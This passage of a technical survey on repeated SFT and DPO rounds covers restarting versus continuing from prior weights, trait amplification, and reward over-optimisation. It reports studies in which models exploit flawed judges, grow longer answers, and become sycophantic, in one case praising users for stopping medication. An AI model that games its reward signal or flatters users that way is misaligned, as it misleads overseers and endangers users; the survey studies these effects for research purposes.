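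These results reverse the usual ranking of SFT and DPO, but only for unreliable supervision. With a perfect judge, DPO did improve on SFT, even when the SFT examples were flawed. The type of error may also matter. Tu and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs and found that DPO tolerated a small share well. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the small model's mistakes were probably systematic, so the larger model could learn them as a pattern. Refinement also restarted from the pretrained weights in every round, while DPO did not, so some of refinement's advantage may come from the restarts rather than from SFT.

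### Repeated DPO and online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, the model generates new samples throughout training, while repeated DPO does so only once per round. Tu and colleagues tested how much sampling less often lowers performance. They ran six rounds of DPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems and labels from an answer key. Performance had nearly levelled off after three rounds at a temperature of 0.7, so they raised the temperature to 1.0 for the next two rounds and 1.2 for the last, which produced more varied samples and further gains.

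The table compares the result with models that other groups trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting model. The first column averages five mathematics tests. The second leaves out two very small ones, which have 40 and 30 problems.

| Training | All five tests | Three larger tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 35.3% |
| Six rounds of DPO | 48.2% | 49.0% |
| GRPO | 43.7% | 49.0% |
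| PPO (SimpleRL-Zero) | 46.9% | 49.2% |
| PPO (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| PURE-VR, another reinforcement learning method | 47.7% | 52.8% |

Tu and colleagues conclude from the average of five tests that repeated DPO matches reinforcement learning. That average depends heavily on the 40-problem test, on which the DPO model solved three more problems than the best reinforcement learning model in the table. On the larger tests, DPO matches the weaker reinforcement learning runs and trails the stronger ones by about four points. It still achieves most of the improvement with far less computing power. The six DPO rounds took about a day on four A800 GPUs, while SimpleRL-Zero took a day and a half on 32 faster H100 GPUs.

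The comparison uses finished models from different groups, so it does not isolate the effect of how often the model generates new samples. Tu and colleagues also did not run repeated SFT on the model's own correct answers, which would have shown how much of the improvement requires DPO. They expect DPO to fall behind in longer and larger training runs because it explores too little, which may help explain why developers of the leading open models have moved to reinforcement learning.

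### From small models to larger ones

Most of this evidence comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on tasks that are easy for today's strongest models. Wu and colleagues repeated part of their study with LLaMA2-70B, using alternation on GSM8K, and some of the results were the same. Accuracy peaked in the fourth round and then fell, the answers became less varied, and the first-round model, given enough attempts, could already solve most of the problems newly solved in later rounds.

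Alternation on GSM8K had lowered Mistral's accuracy on the harder MATH algebra problems, but it raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better from this kind of training. However, they updated all the weights of the smaller models, while for the large one they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. LoRA could also have limited the damage to other skills.

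Ye and colleagues found some evidence that unreliable judges remain a problem at larger model sizes. On GSM8K, label refinement brought larger gains when a 7-billion-parameter model supervised a 70-billion-parameter one than when a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one. DPO did not bring comparable gains at either size.

The coverage rule is harder to extend, because Wu and colleagues ran only one schedule on the 70-billion-parameter model. The rule depends on how well a model matches a task, so a large model on very hard problems might behave like a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH. The rule recommends DPO at high coverage, but that advice is of little use if a strong model makes too few mistakes to form pairs, even with 50 samples per problem. Developers can compare one round of each method on their own model and task with modest compute by using the same samples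 for both, although the method that leads after one round may not lead after five.

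## Restarting from the original model or continuing from the last one

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, label refinement started every round from the pretrained weights, while repeated DPO continued from the previous round's model. Every multi-round recipe involves this choice, which can change the outcome even when the method and the judge stay the same.

### What passes from round to round

A new round can reuse data, weights and, in DPO, a reference model from earlier rounds. Continual training starts each round from the previous round's weights, and DPO usually uses the same checkpoint as its reference. Restarted training starts each round from the original weights, so what the model learned in earlier rounds carries over only through the training data, and any skill or habit from those rounds that does not appear in the sampled responses is lost.

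The starting weights matter because real SFT stops before it fits its data exactly. Suppose that a model scores 50 points higher than the original on some trait, such as flattery. Each new copy restarts from the original and trains on the previous model's unfiltered responses, which closes 80% of the distance between the two. The first copy then scores 40 points above the original, the second 32, and the fifth 16. If training closes 99% of the distance, 41 points remain after 20 rounds. A model that continues from the last one starts at the level of its own data, so only random drift can move it.

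The result is different when a judge favours the trait. If 20% of a model's answers show the trait, and the judge picks such an answer whenever one appears among four samples, the trait appears in 59% of the targets in the first round and 97% in the second. If each model fits its targets exactly, these figures are the same whether training restarts from the original model or continues from the last one. Restarting does not stop the judge from applying the same preference in every round.

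### Effects on task performance

Most direct comparisons favour restarting from the original model. Singh and colleagues did this in every round of ReST-EM to limit drift from the pretrained model, and also tested continuing from the last model on programming problems. Both versions did about equally well on the type of problem they had trained on, but the restarted model did much better on HumanEval, a separate programming test.

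*Interactive Evolution* (2024) found larger differences with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model:

| Tasks | Continued | Restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 78.2 | 85.4 |
| Mathematics | 51.2 | 53.7 |
| Logic | 46.2 | 57.7 |

In *LLM2LLM* (2024), which adds generated examples to a small initial dataset, restarting from the original model improved accuracy by up to 9% over continuing from the last one. The paper suggests that the model that continued overfitted to the initial examples, which it saw again in every round. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) compared starting points for self-training and found that a model that began from an SFT checkpoint reached 96% of the performance of one that began from the base model.

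Researchers who restart must also decide how much old data to keep. In *I-SHEEP* (2024), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did better in the third round when trained only on data from the latest model than when trained on data from all rounds. The earlier data came from weaker models, so including it may have diluted the better examples.

*Diving into Self-Evolving Training for Multimodal Reasoning* (2024) reports the opposite result for models that handle both images and text. The best runs continued from the last checkpoint and kept the optimiser state and learning-rate schedule. With short rounds, this procedure becomes online reinforcement learning. Round length may explain much of the disagreement, since a restarted model has to relearn everything from one batch of data, whereas a continued model can make progress over many small batches.

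Restarting does not prevent overfitting to the training problems. In Singh and colleagues' programming experiments, accuracy on the training problems kept rising, while test accuracy fell in the second round. Each round started from the original model, but the data always came from the same 2,342 problems.

### Llama 3's six rounds

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes restarted training on a much larger scale. Meta put models with up to 405 billion parameters through six rounds of post-training, each with the following steps.

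1. Collect preferences. Annotators compare two responses to each prompt, written by two different models, and rate how strongly they prefer one. They can also edit the preferred response, and the edited version then ranks above both originals.
2. Train a reward model. It starts from the pretrained model and learns from all the preference data collected so far, except pairs in which the responses are too similar.
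3. Sample and select. The latest chat model, usually the best one from the previous round, writes 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picks the best.
4. Run SFT. The pretrained model trains on the selected responses, synthetic data for particular skills and a small amount of human-curated data. For the largest models, this takes about 9,000 steps.
5. Run DPO. The SFT model trains mainly on the latest preference data, with a beta of 0.1 and an NLL term with a weight of 0.2.

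At the reward-model, SFT and DPO stages, Meta also averages several models trained with different data or settings. The prompts become more complex each round as the model improves.

Since SFT restarts from the pretrained weights each round, the gains from one round's DPO carry over to the next mainly through the responses that the DPO model generates. Zhu and colleagues used a similar structure, alternating DPO with distilling the latest DPO model into the original model.

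One drawback of restarting is that the responses in the DPO pairs come from older models, so the data are not strictly on-policy. SFT on the previous model's selected responses should bring the new model closer to those older models before DPO begins. Meta also limits the mismatch by using mostly the newest pairs for DPO, although it trains the reward model on all of them.

Meta also changed the DPO loss to leave out formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, so the loss would push their probability both up and down. Meta found that including them could make the model repeat itself at the end of a response or stop abruptly.

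Unwanted habits still spread through the data. In the early rounds, Meta found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in the training responses. It removed or rewrote some examples and limited the share that contained phrases such as "I'm sorry". In early coding experiments, training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own output did not help and sometimes made it worse. Meta then ran the generated code, returned any errors to the model for correction, and kept only the dialogues that ended with working code.

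ReST-EM's restarted rounds are much simpler than Llama 3's, with no reward model and no DPO stage. Most later pipelines don't repeat SFT and DPO, but the 2026 recipes that train a general model to imitate specialists also transfer behaviour without copying weights. The Llama 3 pipeline doesn't isolate the effect of restarting, because the prompts, human preferences and synthetic data all changed between rounds.

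### Implanted traits under repeated SFT

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied whether repeated training strengthens traits that are not its purpose. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. They gave each model one of seven traits:

- sycophancy
- misanthropy
- hopelessness
- superstitious optimism ("lucky")
- a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss")
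- pessimism about NVIDIA's shares
- misalignment, which they taught with examples of risky financial advice.

The experiments used Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each trait, GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 prompts for trait strength and for coherence, each from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if its trait score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than that of the model that had just acquired the trait.

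In the main SFT runs, the original model first learned the trait from a small set of examples. The resulting "seeded" model then answered open-ended requests for advice. A fresh copy of the original model was trained on those answers, with no judge selecting among them, and the process repeated.

Traits mostly persisted or faded. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and with enough initial examples it lasted for at least 20 rounds. Smaller datasets gave erratic results. The lucky trait grew when the original model had learned it from 24 examples and each later round used 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 initial examples it nearly vanished by the sixth round. Random drift could account for some of this, because a trait that appears in half of a model's answers will typically be over- or under-represented by 9 percentage points in a sample of 30 answers.

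Amplified traits usually came with a loss of coherence. The lucky model ended up writing little except emojis, and hopeless models repeated apologies or single tokens. Sycophancy was a partial exception, because the amplified models fell back on stock praise but remained fluent. They praised users for dangerous plans such as stopping their medication. A loss of coherence is therefore not a reliable warning sign for every trait.

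Roe and colleagues reran the rare cases of growth with new random seeds to check whether the growth was repeatable. When they kept the same seeded model, in which the trait had already been implanted, 43 of 170 reruns amplified the trait, and 36 of these involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the seeded model, only 1 of 170 did. This was partly because it was hard to implant a trait to the same degree twice. For hopelessness, two additional examples could raise the seeded model's score from above 5 to above 40, and another two could raise it above 80. Many retrained models never acquired the trait strongly enough for it to start growing.

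Roe and colleagues also trained models on free-form documents, to imitate on a small scale pretraining on web text written by earlier models. Only 12 of 270 trials amplified a trait. In Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50. But some of these cases recurred with other batch sizes and learning rates, so they were somewhat less fragile than those in the chat experiments.

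These results are reassuring about copying without selection. They apply less to the filtered SFT used in most self-training recipes, where a reward model could favour the same trait in every round.

### Growth under continual DPO

The DPO runs used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and four of the traits. In the first round, the chosen responses came from the examples of the trait and the rejected ones from the original model. After that, the latest model wrote the chosen responses, and the original model still wrote the rejected ones. Each round continued from the latest weights and used them as the reference model. This represents a developer who keeps updating a model for users who always prefer its newest version.

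Roe and colleagues tried betas from 0.025 to 0.4 and between 40 and 160 pairs per round. The lucky trait grew in every run with at least 80 pairs, whatever the beta. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. Coherence scores stayed fairly high, apart from sharp drops in three runs for the lucky trait that combined a small beta with many pairs. In one run for bliss, however, the average sentence had become much shorter by the fourth round.

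Roe and colleagues estimated the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, and found that it rose along with the lucky trait, so the models had not simply settled on one stock answer. The branching factor later fell sharply in the three runs that lost coherence.

The traits mostly stopped growing when each round restarted from the original model. They grew only with a constant learning rate and many pairs per round, and even then they stopped growing after the second round.

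The DPO formula does not predict such a large difference. If the latest model π_t writes the chosen responses and the original model π₀ writes the rejected ones, the same reasoning that gives SPIN's update leads to

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{start}} \left(\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where π_start is both the starting model and the reference. It equals π₀ in restarted training and π_t in continual training. Suppose that 10% of the original model's answers show a trait and 20% of the latest model's do, and treat all answers with the trait as one response and all others as another. With a beta of 0.4, an exact round raises the share to 46% after a restart and 65% without one. Both versions amplify the trait, and smaller betas amplify it more.

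The actual rounds were far from exact. In most runs, each round trained the model on at most 160 pairs, once each in batches of two, so it had at most 80 training steps. A restarted model can move only as far from the original as these steps allow, while a continued model adds them to the steps from earlier rounds. This would also explain why restarted runs showed some growth with larger datasets and a constant learning rate. Restarting may therefore offer less protection in longer rounds. A comparison that matched the total number of steps would test this.

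### Separating the method from the restart

The main experiments can't show whether DPO or continual training caused the growth, because the SFT runs restarted and the DPO runs continued. The appendices and the restarted DPO runs supply most of the missing combinations:

| | Restarted | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on chat answers | Mostly persistence or decay, rarely growth | A similar pattern for hopelessness |
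| SFT on documents | Growth in 12 of 270 trials | No significant growth |
| DPO with the latest answers chosen over the original model's | Little or no growth | Growth in many settings |

Continual SFT slightly changed which runs amplified hopelessness, but not the overall pattern. With the original seeded model, 16 of 30 reruns amplified it, compared with 20 of 30 under restarted SFT. With a retrained seeded model, no reruns amplified it under either method. The continual document runs used only Qwen3-4B-Instruct, so this evidence covers few models and traits, but it suggests that continuing from the last weights is not enough to amplify a trait.

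DPO and SFT also had different targets, since SFT trained the model to copy its predecessor, while DPO trained it to move away from the original model in every round. Roe and colleagues also tried taking the rejected responses from the model two rounds back. The lucky trait still grew, because the preferred response in each pair came from a newer model than the rejected one. The missing tests are continual DPO with a judge that ignores the trait and continual SFT with a judge that favours it. If the trait faded in the first and grew in the second, that would mean the direction of selection matters more than the loss.

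Other differences could matter too. SFT used a peak learning rate 15 times higher than DPO's. The DPO runs also began close to the original model's trait level, while many seeded SFT models already scored high, which left them less room to rise by 15 points.

### Biases that the original model already has

An implanted trait has to compete with the original model's habits. A bias that was there from the start is in a stronger position, because every restart brings it back. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, analyse this with iterated learning, a theory of how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Each learner starts with the same prior belief P₀(h) about which habit h to follow, sees data d from its predecessor, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

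$$P(h \mid d) \propto p(d \mid h)\, P_0(h)$$

The learner then adopts the most probable habit and produces data for its successor. Suppose that the prior favours common words over rare ones by 3 to 1. Even if the data are twice as probable under a preference for rare words, common words remain ahead by 3 to 2, and the next learner is trained only on data from one that favours common words. Ren and colleagues prove that the learners eventually settle on a habit at a peak, possibly local, of the prior among the habits the judge allows.

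This result depends on each learner always adopting the most probable habit. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes the classic alternative, in which learners draw a habit at random according to its probability. The chain then converges to the prior, so a bias returns to its original strength without exceeding it. Either version can explain why implanted traits often faded after restarts. More data per round weakens the influence of the prior, which is consistent with Roe and colleagues' finding that traits persisted with larger samples.

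In one of Ren and colleagues' experiments, a model's bias grew even though its weights never changed. The model was given 20 acronyms with their expansions in its prompt and generated 20 more, which became the examples for the next round. When half of the initial acronyms were common words, the share of common words rose to 96% over repeated rounds. Passing on only the less common acronyms kept that share at about 50%.

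They also ran DPO on Llama-2-7B with fresh samples throughout training and a language model that judged helpfulness. The answers grew much longer than those of models trained with SFT or ordinary reinforcement learning. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth without much loss of helpfulness, although pushing too hard for brevity made the answers less helpful. Ren and colleagues treat the growth as an amplified prior bias, but the effect of the instruction suggests that the judge's preference for long answers was at least partly responsible, and restarting the policy would not remove that preference.

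Political bias also grew in an SFT-only experiment. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, split evenly between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Each model then wrote a synthetic version of every article, and the next model trained on those versions. A classifier labelled 46.8% of the output as right-leaning before fine-tuning, 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles, and 67.6% at the peak in the sixth synthetic generation.

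Two differences may explain why this result appears to contradict Roe and colleagues' finding. GPT-2 already leaned to the right on this task, so the bias did not have to be implanted. The generation was also deterministic, which removes the variation of random sampling. If a right-leaning token has a probability of 55% and the only alternative has 45%, always choosing the more probable token puts the right-leaning one into every such training example. Ren and colleagues' learners similarly always adopt the most probable habit. Much larger models trained on randomly sampled text might behave differently.

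Guo and colleagues provide a closer test of restarting. They trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations, starting each one from the original weights and training it on 50,000 passages written by the previous model. Regular word forms became more common in English, German and Turkish. In English, they also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without filtering, the score peaked at 0.47 in the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping the 70% of passages that did best on comprehension tasks sustained the score, while keeping a random 70% did not. Restarting therefore didn't stop the model's own tendencies from building up through the data, but selecting the data for a relevant quality helped.

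### Adding fixed data to a continual DPO loop

Restarting from the original model after every DPO round makes it harder to accumulate improvements, because the new model keeps only those it can relearn from the training data. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many DPO rounds in a row continue from the previous model, and monitoring traits that users are likely to reward, such as flattery, exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging.

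They also propose interleaving DPO with SFT on a fixed, curated dataset, but have not tested this. The idea resembles the floor that mixing in reference data provides in theory, except that the two kinds of training would alternate. An NLL term on the chosen responses would not have the same effect, because in their set-up the latest model generates those responses, which already contain the trait.

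The proposal's success would depend on how strong the SFT stage is relative to the DPO stage. If each DPO round increases a trait's excess over its level in the curated data by half, each SFT stage must remove at least a third of the enlarged excess to prevent long-run growth. SFT that strong could also erase improvements the developer wants to keep. The curated data would also need to cover the kinds of prompts that elicit the trait, since training on polite answers to factual questions may do little to reduce flattery when users ask for advice.

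## Over-optimisation across rounds

A judge's mistakes can build up over rounds, as the traits did in Roe and colleagues' DPO runs, because every round selects for them again. This leads to over-optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's scores, but human ratings improve only for a while and then often decline.

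Detecting over-optimisation requires a second, more reliable judge. Human ratings are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labels comparisons, a separate proxy reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the proxy. The gold model's scores then show how much the policy has really improved. Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy so that the proxy can't reproduce its scores perfectly. The method can't reveal errors in the gold model.

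### How DPO over-optimises without a reward model

DPO trains on preference pairs that contain the judge's errors, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If the model initially gives long and short answers equally often, a round of DPO that reaches its exact optimum with a beta of 0.1 makes 98% of the model's answers long.

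The implicit reward is also unreliable for responses far from the data. In Liu and colleagues' three-response example, a response that appeared in no comparison could gain probability under the DPO loss. The SFT term they add prevents this.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train a small recurrent network on a single preference between two short sequences of actions. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

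Sampling again in each round reduces this problem because the new pairs consist of the model's current responses, but it doesn't correct a flawed judge.

### When one answer always wins

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains why beta stops keeping the policy close to the reference model when labels never conflict, as when they come from an answer key. The Bradley-Terry model can represent a 100% win rate only as an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives the losing answer zero probability, whatever the value of beta.

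In small datasets, preferences often look unanimous even when judges disagree. If judges prefer the better answer 80% of the time, three comparisons will all favour it 51% of the time. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every preference looks unanimous. DPO lacks the partial protection that a separate reward model offers in practice. A reward model usually doesn't fit such labels exactly, and its finite rewards leave the KL penalty some influence.

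Their remedy is IPO, which maximises the average probability of winning, minus the usual KL penalty. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always counts. The loss for a pair is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

DPO always rewards a larger gap between the two log-ratios, whereas IPO has a target of 1/(2β) and pushes the gap back if it grows beyond that. With β = 0.1, the target is 5, which changes the odds by a factor of 148. The table shows the ideal result for two answers that start at 50% each, when the first is always preferred.

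| | Beta = 0.1 | Beta = 1 | Beta = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer's probability after DPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| First answer's probability after IPO | 99.3% | 62.2% | 52.5% |

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) repeats this argument when presenting an IPO version of its method. But *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO sets the same target for every pair, so it pushes two nearly equal answers as far apart as a good answer and a terrible one.

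IPO's limit also applies only within a round, so it resets if each round's model becomes the next reference. With a beta of 1, the first answer's probability rises from 62% after one exact round to 73% after two and 92% after five.

### Over-optimisation within one round of DPO

Rafailov and colleagues made the first large measurement of over-optimisation in DPO and related methods. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss becomes zero once the margin is large enough. For each model size and method, they tried seven values of beta, which led to different KL divergences from the reference model. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

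As the models' KL divergence from the reference model increased, the win rates of their summaries rose and then fell. Over-optimisation also started early. With a small beta, most of the largest models did best after training on only a quarter of the data, and declined before the end of the first pass.

IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than DPO and SLiC, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The 1-billion-parameter models began to over-optimise almost immediately. The models are small and old by current standards, so the KL values at which their performance peaked are a poor guide for newer models.

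A formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these curves well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here R is the gain in true reward, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks when log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero when log d = a/b, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the data don't establish the exact form of the decline.

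Longer answers contributed to over-optimisation, especially in the smallest model, where length explained more of the variation in the implicit reward than in larger models. But adding a length penalty to DPO did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so the models were also exploiting something other than length.

### Retraining the judge between rounds

The experiments on Reddit summaries used a fixed dataset. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied training in which the judge also learns from new data in every round. They used PPO, so their results apply only indirectly to repeated DPO.

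The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human labellers. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them. A new proxy reward model with 70 million parameters was trained on the labels, and the policy was then trained against it for 6,000 steps of PPO.

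Over-optimisation shrank from round to round as the proxy learned to score the kinds of responses the policy had started to produce. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences when each policy restarted from the SFT model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

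A small gap between proxy and gold scores remained, and average scores understated the disagreement. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that they moved apart again at high KL divergences in every round.

They also tested three design choices.

- Preference data: Training the reward model on the data from all rounds worked best. A mixed sample from all rounds, kept to the size of a single round's data, did only slightly better than the newest data alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having more comparisons, rather than from keeping old ones in the mix.
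- Reward models: Averaging the scores or weights of all the reward models so far did about as well as using only the latest one. With 160 million parameters per reward model, averaging the scores or using the lowest one nearly matched training on all the data.
- Starting weights: Restarting each round from the SFT model was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the last round over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a point between the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement, but didn't rescue the most over-optimised runs.

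The failure to recover suggests that a better judge in a later round can't always undo earlier damage. Wolf and colleagues attribute this failure to a loss of entropy. If a policy writes nearly the same response every time, the new judge has little to choose between.

### Fixed judges and noisy labels

Many DPO loops keep one reward model throughout, so its biases push in the same direction every round. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows how quickly this can lengthen answers. After three rounds without a length penalty, a 7-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 5,600 characters, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. Its raw win rate had risen quickly, but its length-controlled win rate was only 12%. With the penalty, the model's length-controlled win rate was 50.5% and its raw win rate was 50.3%.

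Two studies examine wrong labels instead of a known bias. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and randomly swapped the chosen and rejected responses in some pairs, with new swaps in every round. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) instead put the wrong labels into the data used to train the judge. That judge labelled all three rounds for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table shows how often each model's responses beat those of its own SFT starting point.

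| Experiment | Wrong labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and Xue | None added | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| | 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| | 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| | 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | None added | 53.0% | 78.0% | 84.3% |
| | 30% | 53.4% | 57.6% | 67.2% |
| | 45% | 24.4% | 18.7% | 16.8% |

Fu and Xue's model stayed close to where it began when 50% of the labels were swapped at random, which left the labels with no information. Zhang and colleagues' judge learned from labels that were right slightly more than half the time, yet it did far more damage. This is probably because random errors mostly cancel out, whereas a trained judge makes the same mistakes in every round. Each pair also consisted of the responses that the judge scored highest and lowest, which favours responses whose scores are badly wrong. But with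 30% of labels swapped, the trained judge was the better option, perhaps because it had averaged out much of the noise. The two studies used different models and evaluators, so this comparison is only suggestive.

A single round of DPO on the original pairs was much safer when the labels were very noisy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a model trained this way with 45% label noise still won 52% of comparisons with the SFT model.

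Fu and Xue argue that updating the reference model each round carries errors forward, because the next round measures change from a model that has learned the previous round's wrong labels. They instead average the weights of all the models so far, in proportions fitted to preference data, and use the result as the reference. With 10% of labels swapped, this method's win rate rose in every round and reached 68.4%, compared with 63.7% for a plain average and 59.7% for ordinary repeated DPO.

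The averaged reference also raised the third-round win rate when no labels were swapped, from 63.9% to 70.8%, so it does more than correct for noise. Fu and Xue did not report a run with the original model as a fixed reference, which would have tested their explanation more directly.

The decline at 10% also differs from over-optimisation in the strict sense, because the reward model that labelled the new pairs scored the third-round responses lower than the second-round ones (0.589 compared with 0.621). This points to accumulated training errors rather than exploitation of that reward model.

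### The model as its own judge

A model that judges its own responses may become a better judge as it improves, but it may also reinforce its own blind spots. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama 2 70B. They first ran SFT on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade a response. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale. For each prompt, they paired the answers with the highest and lowest average grades for DPO.

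| | After SFT | After one DPO round | After two DPO rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human comparisons | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Top-graded answers that people also ranked first | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The model's agreement with human comparisons rose slightly, although the new training data contained no grading examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading improved along with general instruction following. The win rates are harder to interpret because answers became 2.3 times as long, the evaluator was another language model, and the scores were not corrected for length. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and their verdicts agreed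 with the trend.

Claude 2's comparisons of successive checkpoints on 253 prompts were used to decide when to stop training. This outside judge may have prevented some of the over-optimisation that a purely self-judging loop would show.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extends the loop by also training the model to judge better, using its own assessments of its judgements. This brought the model's judgements closer to GPT-4's than ordinary self-rewarding did. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the gain did not last into later rounds. The paper attributes this to the model adapting to its own responses, which increasingly differed from the human-written ones in the test. Agreement with another language model is therefore weak evidence that a self-judging loop still follows human preferences.

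In mathematics, a model can grade each step of its reasoning separately. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's step-by-step judgements remained good over several rounds without further training in judging. The model's solutions used fewer steps, but each step became longer, so steps can grow in length even when their number doesn't increase.

DPO also provides an implicit reward that can score any response. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses these scores to label pairs for the next round, a method called DICE. To limit errors, DICE penalises length when it builds the pairs and mixes earlier preference data back in. Its length-controlled win rate still fell in the third round. When the model was instead prompted to grade answers, the win rate also fell, from 21.8% in the second round to 16.9% in the third for an 8-billion-parameter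 Llama model. Both methods reused the same prompts in every round, which the paper suggests may have contributed to the declines.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest caution about using the implicit reward as a judge. They trained a separate reward model and a DPO policy from the same SFT checkpoint on the same pairs. The separate model was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses. When the labels were random, the DPO policy could memorise all of them, while the separate model's accuracy stayed at chance. This supports Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' suggestion that an imperfect fit protects the separate model. Zhang and colleagues note that the comparison holds only for models of the same size, so a large policy's implicit reward could still beat a small reward model.

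*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme case of self-judging, a loop in which a response's reward is its log-probability under the latest model. This reward can make the model more consistent, but it adds no information about whether a confident answer is right. It can also amplify the model's existing preferences faster each round, as in the earlier example with updated scores.

### Choosing when to stop

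The usual training statistics are poor indicators of over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly predicted the quality of DPO models' summaries. With IPO, larger models ranked more pairs correctly and produced better summaries, but the two measures were unrelated among models of the same size.

In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026), the average implicit reward of the chosen responses was more informative. Tang trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle customer-service tasks by calling software tools. The 161 preference pairs came from points where the model's successful and failed attempts at the same task took different actions. Tang tried 16 combinations of beta, learning rate and number of steps, and describes three in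 detail:

| Beta | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | Best overall |
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | Banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | Severe forgetting in airline and retail tasks |

The two failed runs had larger margins than the successful one, and all three ranked between 91% and 94% of pairs correctly, so by those measures the failures looked as good or better. The negative chosen reward meant that the model had become less likely to take correct actions.

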